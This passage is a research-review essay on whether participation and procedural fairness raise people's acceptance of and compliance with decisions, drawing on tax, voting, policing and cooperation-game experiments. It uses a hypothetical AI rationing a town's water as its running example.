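Unlike history, an experiment can separate what people got from how much say they had. In *Outcomes or participation*, Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) had 98 people, most of them students at Trento in Italy, earn 100 units of money by doing a dull task, then asked them to pay 30 units in tax. Nobody would check, and there was no penalty for paying nothing. The money would go to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, the local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked the ones they were happy to fund.

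The researchers described four ways of choosing who got the money and asked how much tax each person would pay under each.

| How the recipient was chosen | Average tax paid, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.3 |
| The most popular body took everything | 8.2 |
| The three most popular bodies shared it | 10.9 |
| Every body got a share in proportion to its support | 11.5 |

People who had a say paid two to three times as much as those who did not, though still far less than the full tax. People also paid about one unit more for each additional recipient of the money they were happy with. The two effects added up, so more influence did not make up for disliking where the money went.

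Participants were also willing to pay about 4 units of their earnings to escape the random system. The amount depended mainly on whether they approved of the three bodies they expected to be most popular. Someone who approved of none of them would pay only about 1 unit, which was not reliably different from zero. Most people seem to have wanted a vote because they expected it to send the money where they wanted.

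Engel and colleagues think that having a say also raised tax payments in itself, because the gaps between the systems stayed the same when they controlled for whether each person approved of the likely winners. But that control could not have changed the gaps. Everybody answered for all four systems, so a fixed fact about a person cannot affect the average gap between systems. Somewhat better evidence is that the gaps were not reliably smaller among people who approved of few recipients, though even they might have preferred a popular charity to the risk of funding the army.

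Engel and colleagues' main experiment did not include a system that imposes a recipient people like, but their pilot study came close. In the pilot, the money went by default to the Red Cross, the most popular choice in an earlier survey. They report that the appeal of this default hid the effects of having a say, so they switched to a random recipient. This suggests that an authority that picked well could have got much of the benefit without a vote.

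Studies outside this laboratory support the same conclusion. Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found in two survey experiments that getting the result they wanted increased people's acceptance of a decision much more than having influence over it. Swedish researchers have found the same. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports a trial of participatory budgeting, in which residents help to decide how government spends money. Participants came away with a lastingly better view of the government's legitimacy, but there was no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Supporters of the ruling party paid more, while others paid less.

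### An AI that delivers

An AI could be a better podestà than any human. It has no relatives or land in the town and does not need to win an election, so it might satisfy people who would gladly leave decisions to someone without a personal stake. It might also enforce rules better. Engel (2026) notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many laws with good aims fail because governments cannot carry them out, and that honest people become less willing to obey when they see others break the rules unpunished. AI could make checks much cheaper and aim them at likely offenders. Farmers who know that their neighbours are not cheating have more reason to keep to the ration.

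On this view, quality and compliance in the earlier model are linked, because a better rule attracts more compliance over time. Suppose that 60% of residents follow the AI's rule in its first year and that every good year wins over another 3%. In its fourth year, the rule would pass the 68% compliance it needs to beat the residents' own rule. But it has to survive until then, and Engel observes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build.

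Residents also have to be able to see that the AI is doing well. If the water table falls by one metre in a year when it would have fallen by three under the old rule, they see only that their wells are lower. Engel cites this lack of information as one reason a government's perceived legitimacy can differ from its performance. Similarly, Levi (2019) argues that in democracies, reliable services are at best necessary, but not sufficient, for people to believe in a government's right to rule.

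Engel's other reason is that most problems have more than one solution, and each favours different people. One ration might cut everyone's water by a fifth, while another spared households and cut the farms by more, and both could leave the same amount in the ground. No fact about the aquifer makes one of them better, so "a good result" means different things to an orchard owner and a tenant with a small garden. Hearing that the AI has performed well will not persuade those who lose.

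The AI would also need its own way of weighing these claims. Engel and two colleagues put moral dilemmas to four language models in 2025. All four models' answers favored diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise live, Claude's answers were very hesitant and the other three models' answers were quite favorable. Telling a model which moral theory to follow changed Gemini's answers a good deal and Llama's hardly at all. A town that chose a different supplier might therefore get a different idea of fairness, and a private company would have had more influence over that idea than the residents. People who suspected this would no longer see the AI as disinterested, which was what made it attractive.

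The position is weakest when results turn bad. The European Central Bank resembles the imagined AI in some ways. It is a body of experts with the narrow task of keeping prices stable, and Scharpf described it in 2003 as more insulated from politicians than any national central bank. That arrangement caused little trouble while the economy was sound. After 2010, when several euro countries could not pay their debts, European institutions and creditor governments made rescue loans conditional on severe spending cuts. In *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse in the euro crisis*, Scharpf (2012) argues that the EU had until then relied on the legitimacy of its member governments, and that the crisis broke this link. In *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap*, he judges that the rescue put democratic self-government at risk.

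Voters who are angry at an elected government can replace it and keep the constitution, so a bad decade need not discredit the whole system. A ruler accepted only for its good results has no such protection. If the wells run dry in the sixth year of the drought, perhaps through no fault of the AI, the residents will lose their only reason to obey it when they most need everyone to save water.

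## Does having a say make people accept decisions they dislike?

Residents who like the water ration will probably keep to it no matter who wrote it. The argument that having a say makes people accept decisions therefore depends on residents who dislike the ration, such as an orchard owner who loses a third of his water. If Tyler is right that people judge an authority largely by how it reaches decisions, a hearing or a vote should make the owner more willing to accept the ration. If people care mainly about results, he will resent the cut whether or not he had a say.

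Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the defeated side's willingness to accept a decision. Remcho notes in *Determinants of Citizens’ Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* that they have mostly studied it in elections, although governments usually adopt policies without a public vote, and those policies often affect people personally.

### Twenty-seven experiments in Sweden

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest test of the question. Its 27 experiments varied how a group or a town reached a decision and recorded whether each participant had wanted that decision. The paper calls the match between a decision and a person's wishes "outcome favourability". It covers more than self-interest, since a driver who could easily afford a congestion charge may still oppose it for the sake of poorer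 drivers.

Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of imagined situations. In most of them, participants read that their municipality might ban religious symbols in schools, and said whether they favoured a ban. They then learned that expert administrators, the local council or the citizens in a referendum had decided for or against it. Other vignettes varied details of the procedure, such as whether people voted in secret or whether representatives were chosen by election or lottery.

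The other nine experiments took place in high school classes and involved real money. The researchers gave each class an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Pupils stated their preference and discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, and the class then decided by a randomly assigned procedure. Swedish classes stay together throughout high school, so pupils on the losing side had to keep studying with those on the winning side.

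Afterwards participants rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision". Getting the result they wanted raised this willingness in all 27 experiments, while the procedure made a reliable difference in only 7. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice as strong as that of the procedure, but the gap is wider in their own estimates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple average of the 27 effects is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure.

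The effect of the outcome was at least double that of the procedure in every experiment but one. In that experiment, the experimenter sided with the losing option and made some classes vote again. Willingness to accept the result was 0.135 higher among pupils in classes whose vote stood. An authority seems to lose more acceptance by openly interfering than it can gain by refining a procedure that is already fair.

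A chance to speak had less effect. Pupils who could discuss the options before an outside expert decided what to do with the money thought the process fairer than pupils who could not, but they were no more willing to accept the decision. These results suggest that if the town's AI held a meeting and then imposed its ration, residents would think the process fairer but dislike the ration just as much. Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision also rarely mattered.

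In the classroom experiments, getting their way raised pupils' acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53 in two vignettes, where they only imagined the choice between the charity and the party. In the classes with real money, the effect was between 0.11 and 0.36. People may therefore accept a real defeat more readily than they expect when they imagine one, although the sum was small and the pupils knew one another.

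### Why perceived fairness is a poor guide to what a procedure can do

The first of the experiments shows why earlier research gave procedures more credit. It involved 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station, who read about the ban on religious symbols. The researchers estimated each step between the procedure and people's reactions to it:

1. Holding a referendum, instead of leaving the decision to experts, raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.285.
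2. A person who thought the process completely fair was 0.378 more willing to accept the decision than one who thought it completely unfair.
3. The referendum therefore raised acceptance, by way of perceived fairness, by 0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108.
4. A slight effect in the other direction, −0.011, reduced the total to 0.097.

Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much as a referendum did. On the original seven-point scale, a referendum raised acceptance by roughly 0.6 points and a favourable decision by 2.4 points. Most of the gain from a favourable decision (0.323) was direct. The other 0.074 came about because people who got their way thought the process fairer and so accepted its result more readily.

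The researchers repeated the test on 1,001 adults from a web panel of randomly recruited Swedes. This time the question was whether to ban begging, then a national controversy, and either a referendum or the local council would decide it.

| Effect, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Travellers, referendum or experts | National panel, referendum or council |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 |
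| Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| Referendum on acceptance, through fairness | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| Referendum on acceptance, in total | 0.097 | 0.024 |
| Preferred result on acceptance, in total | 0.397 | 0.416 |

The total effect of a referendum in the national panel is too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who had asked people only how fair the process seemed and whether they accepted the decision would still have found the strong link in the second row, and might have concluded that fair procedures lead people to accept decisions.

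That conclusion has two problems. First, the figure of 0.467 compares someone who sees the process as completely unfair with someone who sees it as completely fair, and no available reform moves people that far. Holding a referendum moved them about an eighth of that distance. Second, people who got the result they wanted rated the process as fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments. Perceived fairness and acceptance would therefore rise and fall together even if every authority used the same procedure, because satisfied people would score high on both.

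Few studies have tested whether changing a procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision. Esaiasson and colleagues examined 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009 and found only 52 that experimentally varied the procedure. Just three of these looked at whether people accepted a decision. Tyler's surveys in Chicago and New York relied on how fair people thought the authorities were, rather than varying the procedure.

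The link between perceived fairness and acceptance remains uncertain even in the Swedish experiments. The researchers could randomly assign people a procedure but not an opinion of it, and they acknowledge that influence probably runs in both directions. Someone who has accepted a decision may call the process fair for that reason. This uncertainty does not affect the total effects of the procedures on acceptance, which are what matter to a council choosing a procedure.

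Arnesen, whose survey experiments also found that the outcome counted for much more than influence, takes this as support for the stealth democracy thesis.

### What these results mean for a vote on the ration

In the earlier illustration, the residents' own rule beat the AI's because it raised compliance from 60% to 80%. The Swedish effects are on stated willingness, so they do not translate directly into compliance. But if a vote raised compliance by 10 percentage points, roughly in line with the 0.097 among the travellers, the residents' rule would achieve 85 × 0.7 = 59.5. That is just below the 60 that the AI's rule achieves when the town imposes it, and the council would also have to pay for the meetings.

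This calculation leaves out the possibility that a vote leads to a different decision, one that more people like. The experiments rightly compare procedures that reach the same decision, to isolate the procedure's effect, but a real town's vote may have both effects. Suppose the residents' rule suits 70% of them and the AI's suits only 50%. Using the travellers' figures, the extra 20% who get what they want would raise average acceptance by 0.2 × 0.397 = 0.079, almost as much as the referendum itself does. Much of the acceptance gained through participation would then come from the more popular decision. An AI that asked residents what they wanted, and gave it to them, could achieve that part of the gain too.

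The experiments also provide little evidence about truly bad procedures. The alternatives to a referendum were decisions by a local school agency or an elected council, both lawful and familiar to Swedes. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic authority has little to gain from improving on its current arrangements. That conclusion may not apply to an AI that nobody authorised to ration water, because it would not start with such arrangements.

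### Strong convictions and single cases

Participation may help least with the people whose resistance is most dangerous. According to Esaiasson and colleagues, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argue that seeing a procedure as fair matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome. On this account, a resident who thinks it wrong to let orchards die so that others can fill swimming pools would not change his mind because most of the town voted for it. Napier and Tyler have criticised the theory, but survey experiments by Earle and Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States found a similar pattern. When an issue was important to people, the procedure made no difference to their reactions.

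The kind of decision studied may also explain why Tyler's work and the Swedish experiments differ. Most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit or a traffic stop, but the Swedish team studied policies that bind many people at once. The psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind have suggested that procedure matters less for policies because people react to them collectively.

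A water ration is a policy, and the farmers will probably judge it by how much water it leaves them. But a farmer may also ask for an exemption because a pump failed or a child is ill, and that request is much closer to the cases Tyler studied. The town might gain more acceptance by hearing such appeals properly than by putting the ration to a vote.

### People who lost a vote

Werner and Marien (2020) judge participation more favourably in *Process vs. Outcome?*, partly because they argue that it should be compared with decisions by elected representatives, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners. They analysed 12 experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. In all 12, people thought the process was fairer when citizens took part than when representatives decided alone, even if they disliked the result.

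This does not contradict the Swedish findings, since Esaiasson and colleagues also found that people usually saw referendums as fairer. The disagreement is about how much that perceived fairness matters. Werner and Marien compared perceived fairness, which leaves open whether the losers were more willing to accept the decision.

Losing a real vote may do little to reduce people's support for the political system. Sofie Marien and a colleague surveyed 1,049 people before and after a contested local referendum, in the Belgian neighbourhood that held it and in a comparable one that did not. Support rose in the neighbourhood with the referendum, but the increase came from the winners and was not explained by being involved or by thinking the process fair. Support among the losers did not fall significantly.

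People who lose a vote tend to be most positive about the process when they have argued the matter out in person. In June 2023, about a hundred residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, spent a weekend discussing four possible changes to local elections, such as internet voting and compulsory voting. They heard an expert set out the arguments on each, talked in small groups, and then voted by secret ballot. Blais, Daoust and colleagues, in *Losers’ Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, asked them afterwards how satisfied they were with how the assembly had gone. Of the 101 who answered, 42 had never been on the losing side, 38 had lost once, 14 twice and 7 three times. Only two people were dissatisfied, and each had lost one vote.

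Blais and colleagues also cite earlier assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, which met for months and where over 80% of the losing side were satisfied with the decision. The Longueuil participants were volunteers who were more interested in politics than most people in Quebec, the topics were not heated, and everyone knew that the assembly had no power to change anything. Losing a vote on internet voting over a weekend is a much smaller loss than losing a third of one's water, and asking people how well an event went does not measure whether they accept its result.

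A town also has to persuade the people who did not take part. In 2022, Luxembourg's government asked 100 randomly selected people to propose climate policies over five weekends, and many of their 56 recommendations were strict. In *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025) asked 1,777 residents who had not taken part about five of the strict recommendations, including a higher tax on fossil fuels, lower speed limits and a compulsory cut in livestock numbers. On average, respondents rated the acceptability of carrying them out at 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10.

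Acceptance depended most on whether people agreed with the proposal. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.88 more points of acceptance, though this figure is probably inflated, since agreeing with a speed limit and finding it acceptable are almost the same thing. People's opinion of citizens' assemblies as a way of making decisions had no effect on acceptance in the sample as a whole. Among those who disliked the proposals, however, people with a better opinion of assemblies were more willing to see the government carry the proposals out.

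Paulis and colleagues take this as a sign that assemblies can win the consent of people who oppose strict climate policies. It is the most encouraging result for participation, because the argument from acceptance depends on winning over these people. But it is a correlation. People who like assemblies may also be more trusting or easy-going, and the statistical controls may not have removed all such differences. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their experiments, but did not find that fairness had a stronger effect among losers.

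In *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, Billen and Bernhard-Rump report on an online experiment in Germany in which 1,552 people discussed either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol for ten days and then voted. Winners accepted the result more than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who felt that the discussion had included a variety of views. An AI feature that suggested replying to people on the other side influenced that feeling a little, though the overall effects were modest.

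A government can also lose whatever goodwill an assembly creates by ignoring its advice. Luxembourg's assembly wanted a carbon tax of €200 a tonne, but the government only raised the tax from €20 to €30. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested how the public reacts to ignored advice in an experiment in Ireland, and concluded that the gains in perceived legitimacy can disappear.

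### Losing again and again

Losers in a democracy are asked to be patient because they may win next time, but that means little to a permanent minority, such as farmers in a town where most voters are householders. In *The Effect of Repeated Losses on Legitimacy Perceptions*, Marien, Kern and Muradova studied what happens to people who keep losing. In early 2019, 2,146 people in Ireland voted in three mock referendums on real proposals, including one to lower the voting age. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether the majority agreed with them, choosing the answer at random.

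After the first vote, losers were 1.79 points less willing than winners to accept the result, on a seven-point scale. Among people who lost the third vote, those who had also lost one earlier vote were less willing to accept the result, and those who had lost both were the least willing. People also rated the process as less fair with each defeat, although it never changed. Only those who lost all three votes rated the political system as a whole lower than people who had won all three. The differences were small, at 0.26 points on a ten-point scale of satisfaction with democracy and 0.70 points on a forty-point scale of political trust.

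The experiment asked people to imagine three defeats within one survey, so it can't show the effect of losing votes about one's livelihood for ten years. Those losses might do far more damage, or they might become routine. Still, the experiment suggests that a yearly vote on the ration could turn the farmers against the voting itself. Bargaining, in which the farmers must agree to the result, would protect them better than majority rule. An AI might also protect them better if it spread the cuts around so that the same people did not lose every year.

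### From opinions to obedience

None of the studies of losing voters checked whether people later obeyed the decision. The Swedish question was about complying, but the answers showed only what people intended to do. Research on policing comes closer to measuring behaviour, because the police deal with people who can obey or break a rule.

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, reviewed police programmes in which officers tried to treat the public fairly, for instance by inviting people to take part, staying neutral or showing respect. All the effects they examined were positive, and those on satisfaction, confidence, perceived fairness, compliance and cooperation were statistically significant. The effect on legitimacy was not significant, which fits poorly with Tyler's view that fair treatment leads to obedience through legitimacy.

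Satisfaction, confidence and perceived fairness are attitudes. Compliance and cooperation count as behaviour only if researchers observe whether people obey, rather than ask whether they would. Obeying a polite officer at the roadside also differs from obeying the law a month later on an empty road.

A well-known trial in Queensland, Australia, shows how little participation procedural justice programmes may involve. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) describes how officers at sobriety checkpoints explained why they were there, told drivers they had been stopped at random, asked them what the police should prioritise, and thanked them. Drivers could give their views, but nothing they said could affect the stop. Because drivers have little choice about obeying at a checkpoint, the trial is better evidence of how courtesy affects their opinions than of whether they comply willingly.

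Surveys supply most of the remaining evidence. Across 123 studies of policing, with about 200,000 participants, the correlation between perceived procedural justice and perceived legitimacy is 0.41. It is stronger among younger people and in more developed countries. The correlation is substantial, but both measures are opinions. In the studies that also measured whether people identified with the police or with a community the police represent, that identification accounted for only about 15% of the link between fairness and legitimacy. Showing people that they belong therefore seems to explain only part of how fair treatment works.

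Fewer studies examine compliance. Researchers pooled 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018 that covered some or all of the links between procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply, including in studies that followed the same people over time. Perceived procedural justice also predicted compliance directly, but this link was fairly weak and disappeared in those longitudinal studies. The pattern fits Tyler's account, but it does not show that treating people better would make them more obedient.

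Nagin and Telep (2020) make this objection in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*. They accept that fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance go together, but see no good evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly changes how they view the authorities and, as a result, how they behave. Tyler read an earlier version of their argument as a complaint that nobody had run the right randomised experiment. They reply that the problem is more basic, because people's views of the police come from a lifetime of history, culture, community and family, and a few encounters with polite officers are unlikely to change them.

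Nagin and Telep concede that newer research is somewhat encouraging, but the effects it finds are again on attitudes. Training can change officers' attitudes, and community policing with elements of procedural justice can improve residents' opinions of the police. Nagin and Telep also think the police should treat people fairly whether or not it reduces crime.

Thacher agrees that there is convincing evidence of an association but little evidence of cause, and adds that researchers have not shown that fair treatment matters more than fair outcomes. In his example from Milwaukee, surveys found that support for the police among people whom officers had stopped varied a good deal with what happened to them, such as whether a driver got a ticket or officers searched the car. The department told its officers to be respectful, but also to give warnings instead of tickets where they could. It tried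 to keep public support mainly by giving people fewer results to resent, an approach the Swedish experiments support.

Nagin and Telep's doubts are strongest for theft and violence, because nearly everyone already thinks the laws against them are right, and courteous treatment can add little to that belief. Residents did not grow up believing that it is wrong to run a pump after dark, so the way the town introduces a new water ration may affect whether they come to believe it. But their opinion of the council may be decades old, and one round of well-run meetings may not change it much.

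## Do people follow a rule better when they chose it?

Experimental economists study compliance by putting people in situations where they can gain by cheating and recording who cheats, rather than asking them what they would accept. They test whether the same rule works better when the people under it chose it by vote than when somebody imposed it. The democracy premium is the extra cooperation that comes from choosing the rule, after allowing for who voted for it. Alexis de Tocqueville described something like it in the 1830s, when he wrote that a law's popular origin "impairs the excellence and wisdom of legislation" but "contributes prodigiously to increase its power". In the terms of the earlier model, he thought a vote lowers *q* and raises *c*.

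The effect of choosing a rule on compliance is hard to measure in real towns. A town that votes for strict water rationing may be full of people who would have saved water anyway, so their compliance after the vote is weak evidence that voting made a difference.

### A vote that only sometimes counts

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired every student with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points a student earned, with 50 points worth one dollar.

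| Student's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn 40 each when they could have earned 50 by cooperating. Farmers who share an aquifer face a similar problem, since each gains by pumping more but all lose when everyone does. The students' cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

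Each group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the reward for doing so from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating earns more points than defecting only if the partner also cooperates. A student can therefore expect to gain by cooperating only if the chance that the partner will cooperate is above 30/32, or about 94%.

After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If it did not, the computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned which of these had happened and played ten more rounds. Some now faced a fine that their group had chosen, and others faced an identical fine that the computer had imposed without counting their votes.

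In the next round, 72% of students cooperated under a chosen fine and 50% under an imposed one. This gap overstates the effect of choosing, because groups that adopted the fine contained more people who had voted for it, and those people cooperated more in any case. Comparing students who voted the same way is fairer. The computer counted or overrode the vote at random, so any difference in these students' behaviour must come from whether the fine was chosen or imposed.

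| Cooperation in the first round after the vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when it was chosen rather than imposed, while opponents at first cooperated no more. In some later rounds, opponents also cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

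### Separating the vote from the voters

Dal Bó and colleagues used these figures to divide up the effect of adopting the fine.

1. Cooperation was 72.2% in groups that voted the fine in and 17.5% in groups that voted it down, a difference of 54.7 percentage points.
2. Supporters made up 55 of the 72 students in the first set of groups but only 25 of the 80 in the second. With the same mix of voters, the second set would have cooperated 4.3 points more. This part is selection.
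3. Where the computer ignored the votes, the fine raised cooperation by 36 points, adjusted to the same mix of voters. This part is the effect of the rule itself.
4. The remaining 14 points are the democracy premium.

The fine therefore raised cooperation by 36 points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when the group chose it, which is 40% more. (Working from the published cooperation rates gives 35 and 15 for the last two parts, a slightly larger premium.)

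A council deciding whether to hold a vote cannot know how it will go, so it would need to compare all the groups that could vote with those that had the fine imposed. In the experiment, 47% of students voted against a fine that would have helped them, and 20 of the 38 groups whose votes counted ended up without it. Across all 38 groups, 43% of students cooperated in the first round after the vote, compared with 50% where the computer imposed the fine. Over all ten rounds, 37% cooperated in the groups that could vote and 33% under the imposed fine. With so few groups, neither difference means much. The extra cooperation from choosing the fine seems to have roughly offset the risk that people would vote against it.

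### Selection, signalling and motivation

Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, review the research on voting and cooperation and describe three channels through which a vote could raise cooperation:

- Selection means that people who tend to cooperate are also more likely to vote for rules that support cooperation.
- Signalling means that a vote for the ration tells the neighbours that the voter intends to keep to it. People who are willing to save if others do can then go ahead.
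- Motivation means that taking part makes people more willing to obey, for instance because the rule seems more legitimate or because they like to run their own affairs.

If selection explains the effect, the council has no reason to hold a vote, since the vote would reveal which towns have cooperative residents without making anyone more cooperative. If signalling explains it, the council has a weak reason, since residents only need to know that their neighbours support the ration. An AI could poll them and publish the result without giving them any power over the decision. The argument that people must take part in decisions for the results to be accepted therefore depends mostly on motivation.

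Dal Bó and colleagues tested signalling in further sessions with 148 students, in which the computer told each group whether at least two members had voted for the fine. Among supporters who had this information and whose fine came from the computer, 62.5% cooperated, compared with 58% in the first sessions and 82% under a chosen fine. Information therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The premium came from supporters with lower maths scores, who cooperated far more under a chosen fine (86% against 38%). Those with high scores, who were best placed to draw conclusions from a vote, cooperated about equally under both kinds of fine (77% and 76%).

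The effect that remains after accounting for selection and signalling could come from something other than motivation. When cooperating is worthwhile only if others are almost certain to cooperate, a vote may simply lead everyone to expect the same thing. The experiment also compared a vote that counted with one the computer ignored, whereas the town would otherwise hold no vote. Some students may have cooperated less because they resented being ignored. In the Swedish classrooms, pupils were less willing to accept a result after the experimenter made them vote again. At Brown, there is little sign of such resentment in groups without a fine. Cooperation in those groups was 15% when the computer had ignored the vote and 17.5% when it had counted it, but it was already so low that it could hardly fall.

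The most direct comparison uses only groups that split two against two, because chance alone determined whether and how they got the fine. In the ten rounds after the vote, groups that got the fine through the vote cooperated 52% of the time, and groups that got it from the computer cooperated 44% of the time. Only 23 groups tied, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Elected leaders and leaders chosen by lot

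Most people who live under democratic rules voted only on who would make them. An experiment at Hamburg University between 2016 and 2019 tested whether people also follow a rule better when they elected the person who chose it. The 280 participants, nearly all students, played the same kind of dilemma in groups of four. Everyone stated whether they wanted the fine. Half the groups then elected one member as leader, having seen how each had played, and a lottery picked the leader in the other half. The computer followed the leader's choice half the time and otherwise decided at random. Everybody learned what the leader had chosen even when the computer did not follow it, so signalling could not explain a difference.

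| Percentage points of cooperation | Direct vote (Brown) | Elected leader (Hamburg) | Leader chosen by lot (Hamburg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference between having and rejecting the fine | 54.7 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Selection | 4.3 | 1.1 | 22.2 |
| The rule itself | 36 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Democracy premium | 14 | 47.2 | 19.1 |

For elected leaders, the premium makes up 78% of the total. For leaders chosen by lot, the remaining 19.1 points are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Elected leaders had cooperated less than other members in the first ten rounds (2.5 times against 3.5), so greater cooperation on their part doesn't explain the response. How the leader got the job apparently mattered. An AI that a company installs in the town would be more like the leader chosen by lot, while an AI that works under an elected council might share some of the council's standing.

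Much of the 47.2 figure comes from what happened when leaders refused the fine. Cooperation was 25% after an elected leader refused it, but 56% when the computer left the group without a fine. A second method puts the gain from an elected leader adopting the fine at 14 points and the loss from refusing it at 30. If the town's council publicly rejected rationing, residents might cheat more than if nobody had raised the subject.

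The contrast between elected leaders and leaders chosen by lot is also less certain than it looks. When the leader's choice brought in the fine, 85% of people cooperated under elected leaders and 80% under leaders chosen by lot. The difference was larger in the comparison groups, where a computer imposed the same fine and 69% cooperated in the elected version and 80% in the lottery version. This may be chance, or people may have objected more when the computer overrode someone they had elected.

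### People who voted against the rule

Dal Bó and colleagues found no immediate effect on people who had voted against the fine. In the Hamburg experiment, opponents of the fine cooperated more when an elected leader introduced it (64%) than when the computer did (40%), but these figures come from only 14 and 10 people.

*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, 2017) examined this more closely. Participants in Mannheim played in groups of three, and each began every round with 20 units of money. Each unit a player put into a common fund gave half a unit to every member, so the group gained and the giver lost. The groups could adopt a rule that everyone should put in all 20 units, with a fine of 4 for anyone who did not. Players could still gain by breaking the rule, much as people can with a weakly enforced water ration, because putting in all 20 units cost a player 10 on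 balance, more than the fine.

Of the 402 participants, 73% voted for the rule. As at Brown, the computer sometimes ignored the vote. In some of these groups, it also told members whether the majority had wanted the rule, which separates the effect of the vote itself from the effect of knowing what the majority wanted.

| Average contribution in the first round after the vote, out of 20 | Voted for the rule | Voted against the rule |
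|---|---|---|
| The group chose the rule | 16.4 | 14.7 |
| The computer imposed it and said that most members had wanted it | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| The computer imposed it and gave no information about the vote | 17.4 | 9.8 |

Supporters of the rule gave about the same amount in all three cases, but opponents gave far more when the vote had counted. Markussen and Tyran instead describe the result as a gain among supporters cancelled out by a loss among the overruled. Gallier's figures do not show this. They suggest that people will keep to a rule they dislike if the majority really decided it.

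This is the finding the argument from acceptance needs, but the average contribution of 2.0 comes from only four participants. The 13 opponents who heard nothing about the vote better represent people in a town that never holds one, and compared with them the gain is about 5 units, not 13. Opponents were also a minority. Across all participants, contributions were 8.2 units higher where groups adopted the rule than where they rejected it. The rule itself accounted for 7.1 of these units and the premium for 1.0, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and a premium as large as the one at Brown.

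### How general the premium is

Markussen and Tyran conclude that the premium "cannot be considered a stylized fact", meaning a regularity researchers can take for granted. They list 24 studies that found a positive effect of democracy, 11 with mixed or insignificant results, and five with no effect or a negative one, especially for overruled minorities. Counting studies is a crude way to weigh evidence, since many of the 24 did not separate the effect of voting from differences among the voters, as Dal Bó and colleagues did, but the premium evidently depends on circumstances.

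Whether people follow a rule better when they chose it seems to depend partly on how severe its penalties are. Gallier argues that strong penalties produce high cooperation even when an authority imposes them, so a vote can add little. Participation should then matter most for rules that are hard to enforce, such as a limit on water drawn from private wells.

Letting people vote on a rule may also have less effect when there are more voters. In an experiment that the review describes, Jensen and Markussen let groups vote on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. They explain this by signalling, since one person's vote reveals more in a small group. It may also matter that each vote is more likely to change the result in a small group. When the computer counted the votes at Brown, each student had roughly a 37% chance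 of changing the result. In an evenly split town of 10,000 voters the chance is under 1%, and in a town that is not evenly split it is practically zero. A single voter among millions can express a view but has almost no chance of changing the result. Markussen and Tyran say that little is known about whether the effect persists in large electorates, and Dal Bó and colleagues doubt that their result extends to a state or nation.

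Culture may matter as much. Gallier took the rule and the fine of 4 from an experiment that Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld ran in Switzerland, where the rule worked much better when people voted for it. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated that experiment with students and workers in China, people cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule. They attribute this to the importance of authoritarian norms there. Experiments in Uganda and Egypt found that elected leaders brought benefits, so the difference is not simply between the West and everywhere else. The results suggest that people obey whatever they regard as the proper source of rules. Where people have long accepted orders from above, they might obey an AI appointed by a respected government without a vote.

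The benefit of a vote can also depend on whether people can talk first. In an experiment by Kent Messer and colleagues, groups that voted to play a cooperation game contributed more than groups that had to play it, but only if members could first make nonbinding promises to each other.

### Villages and irrigation canals

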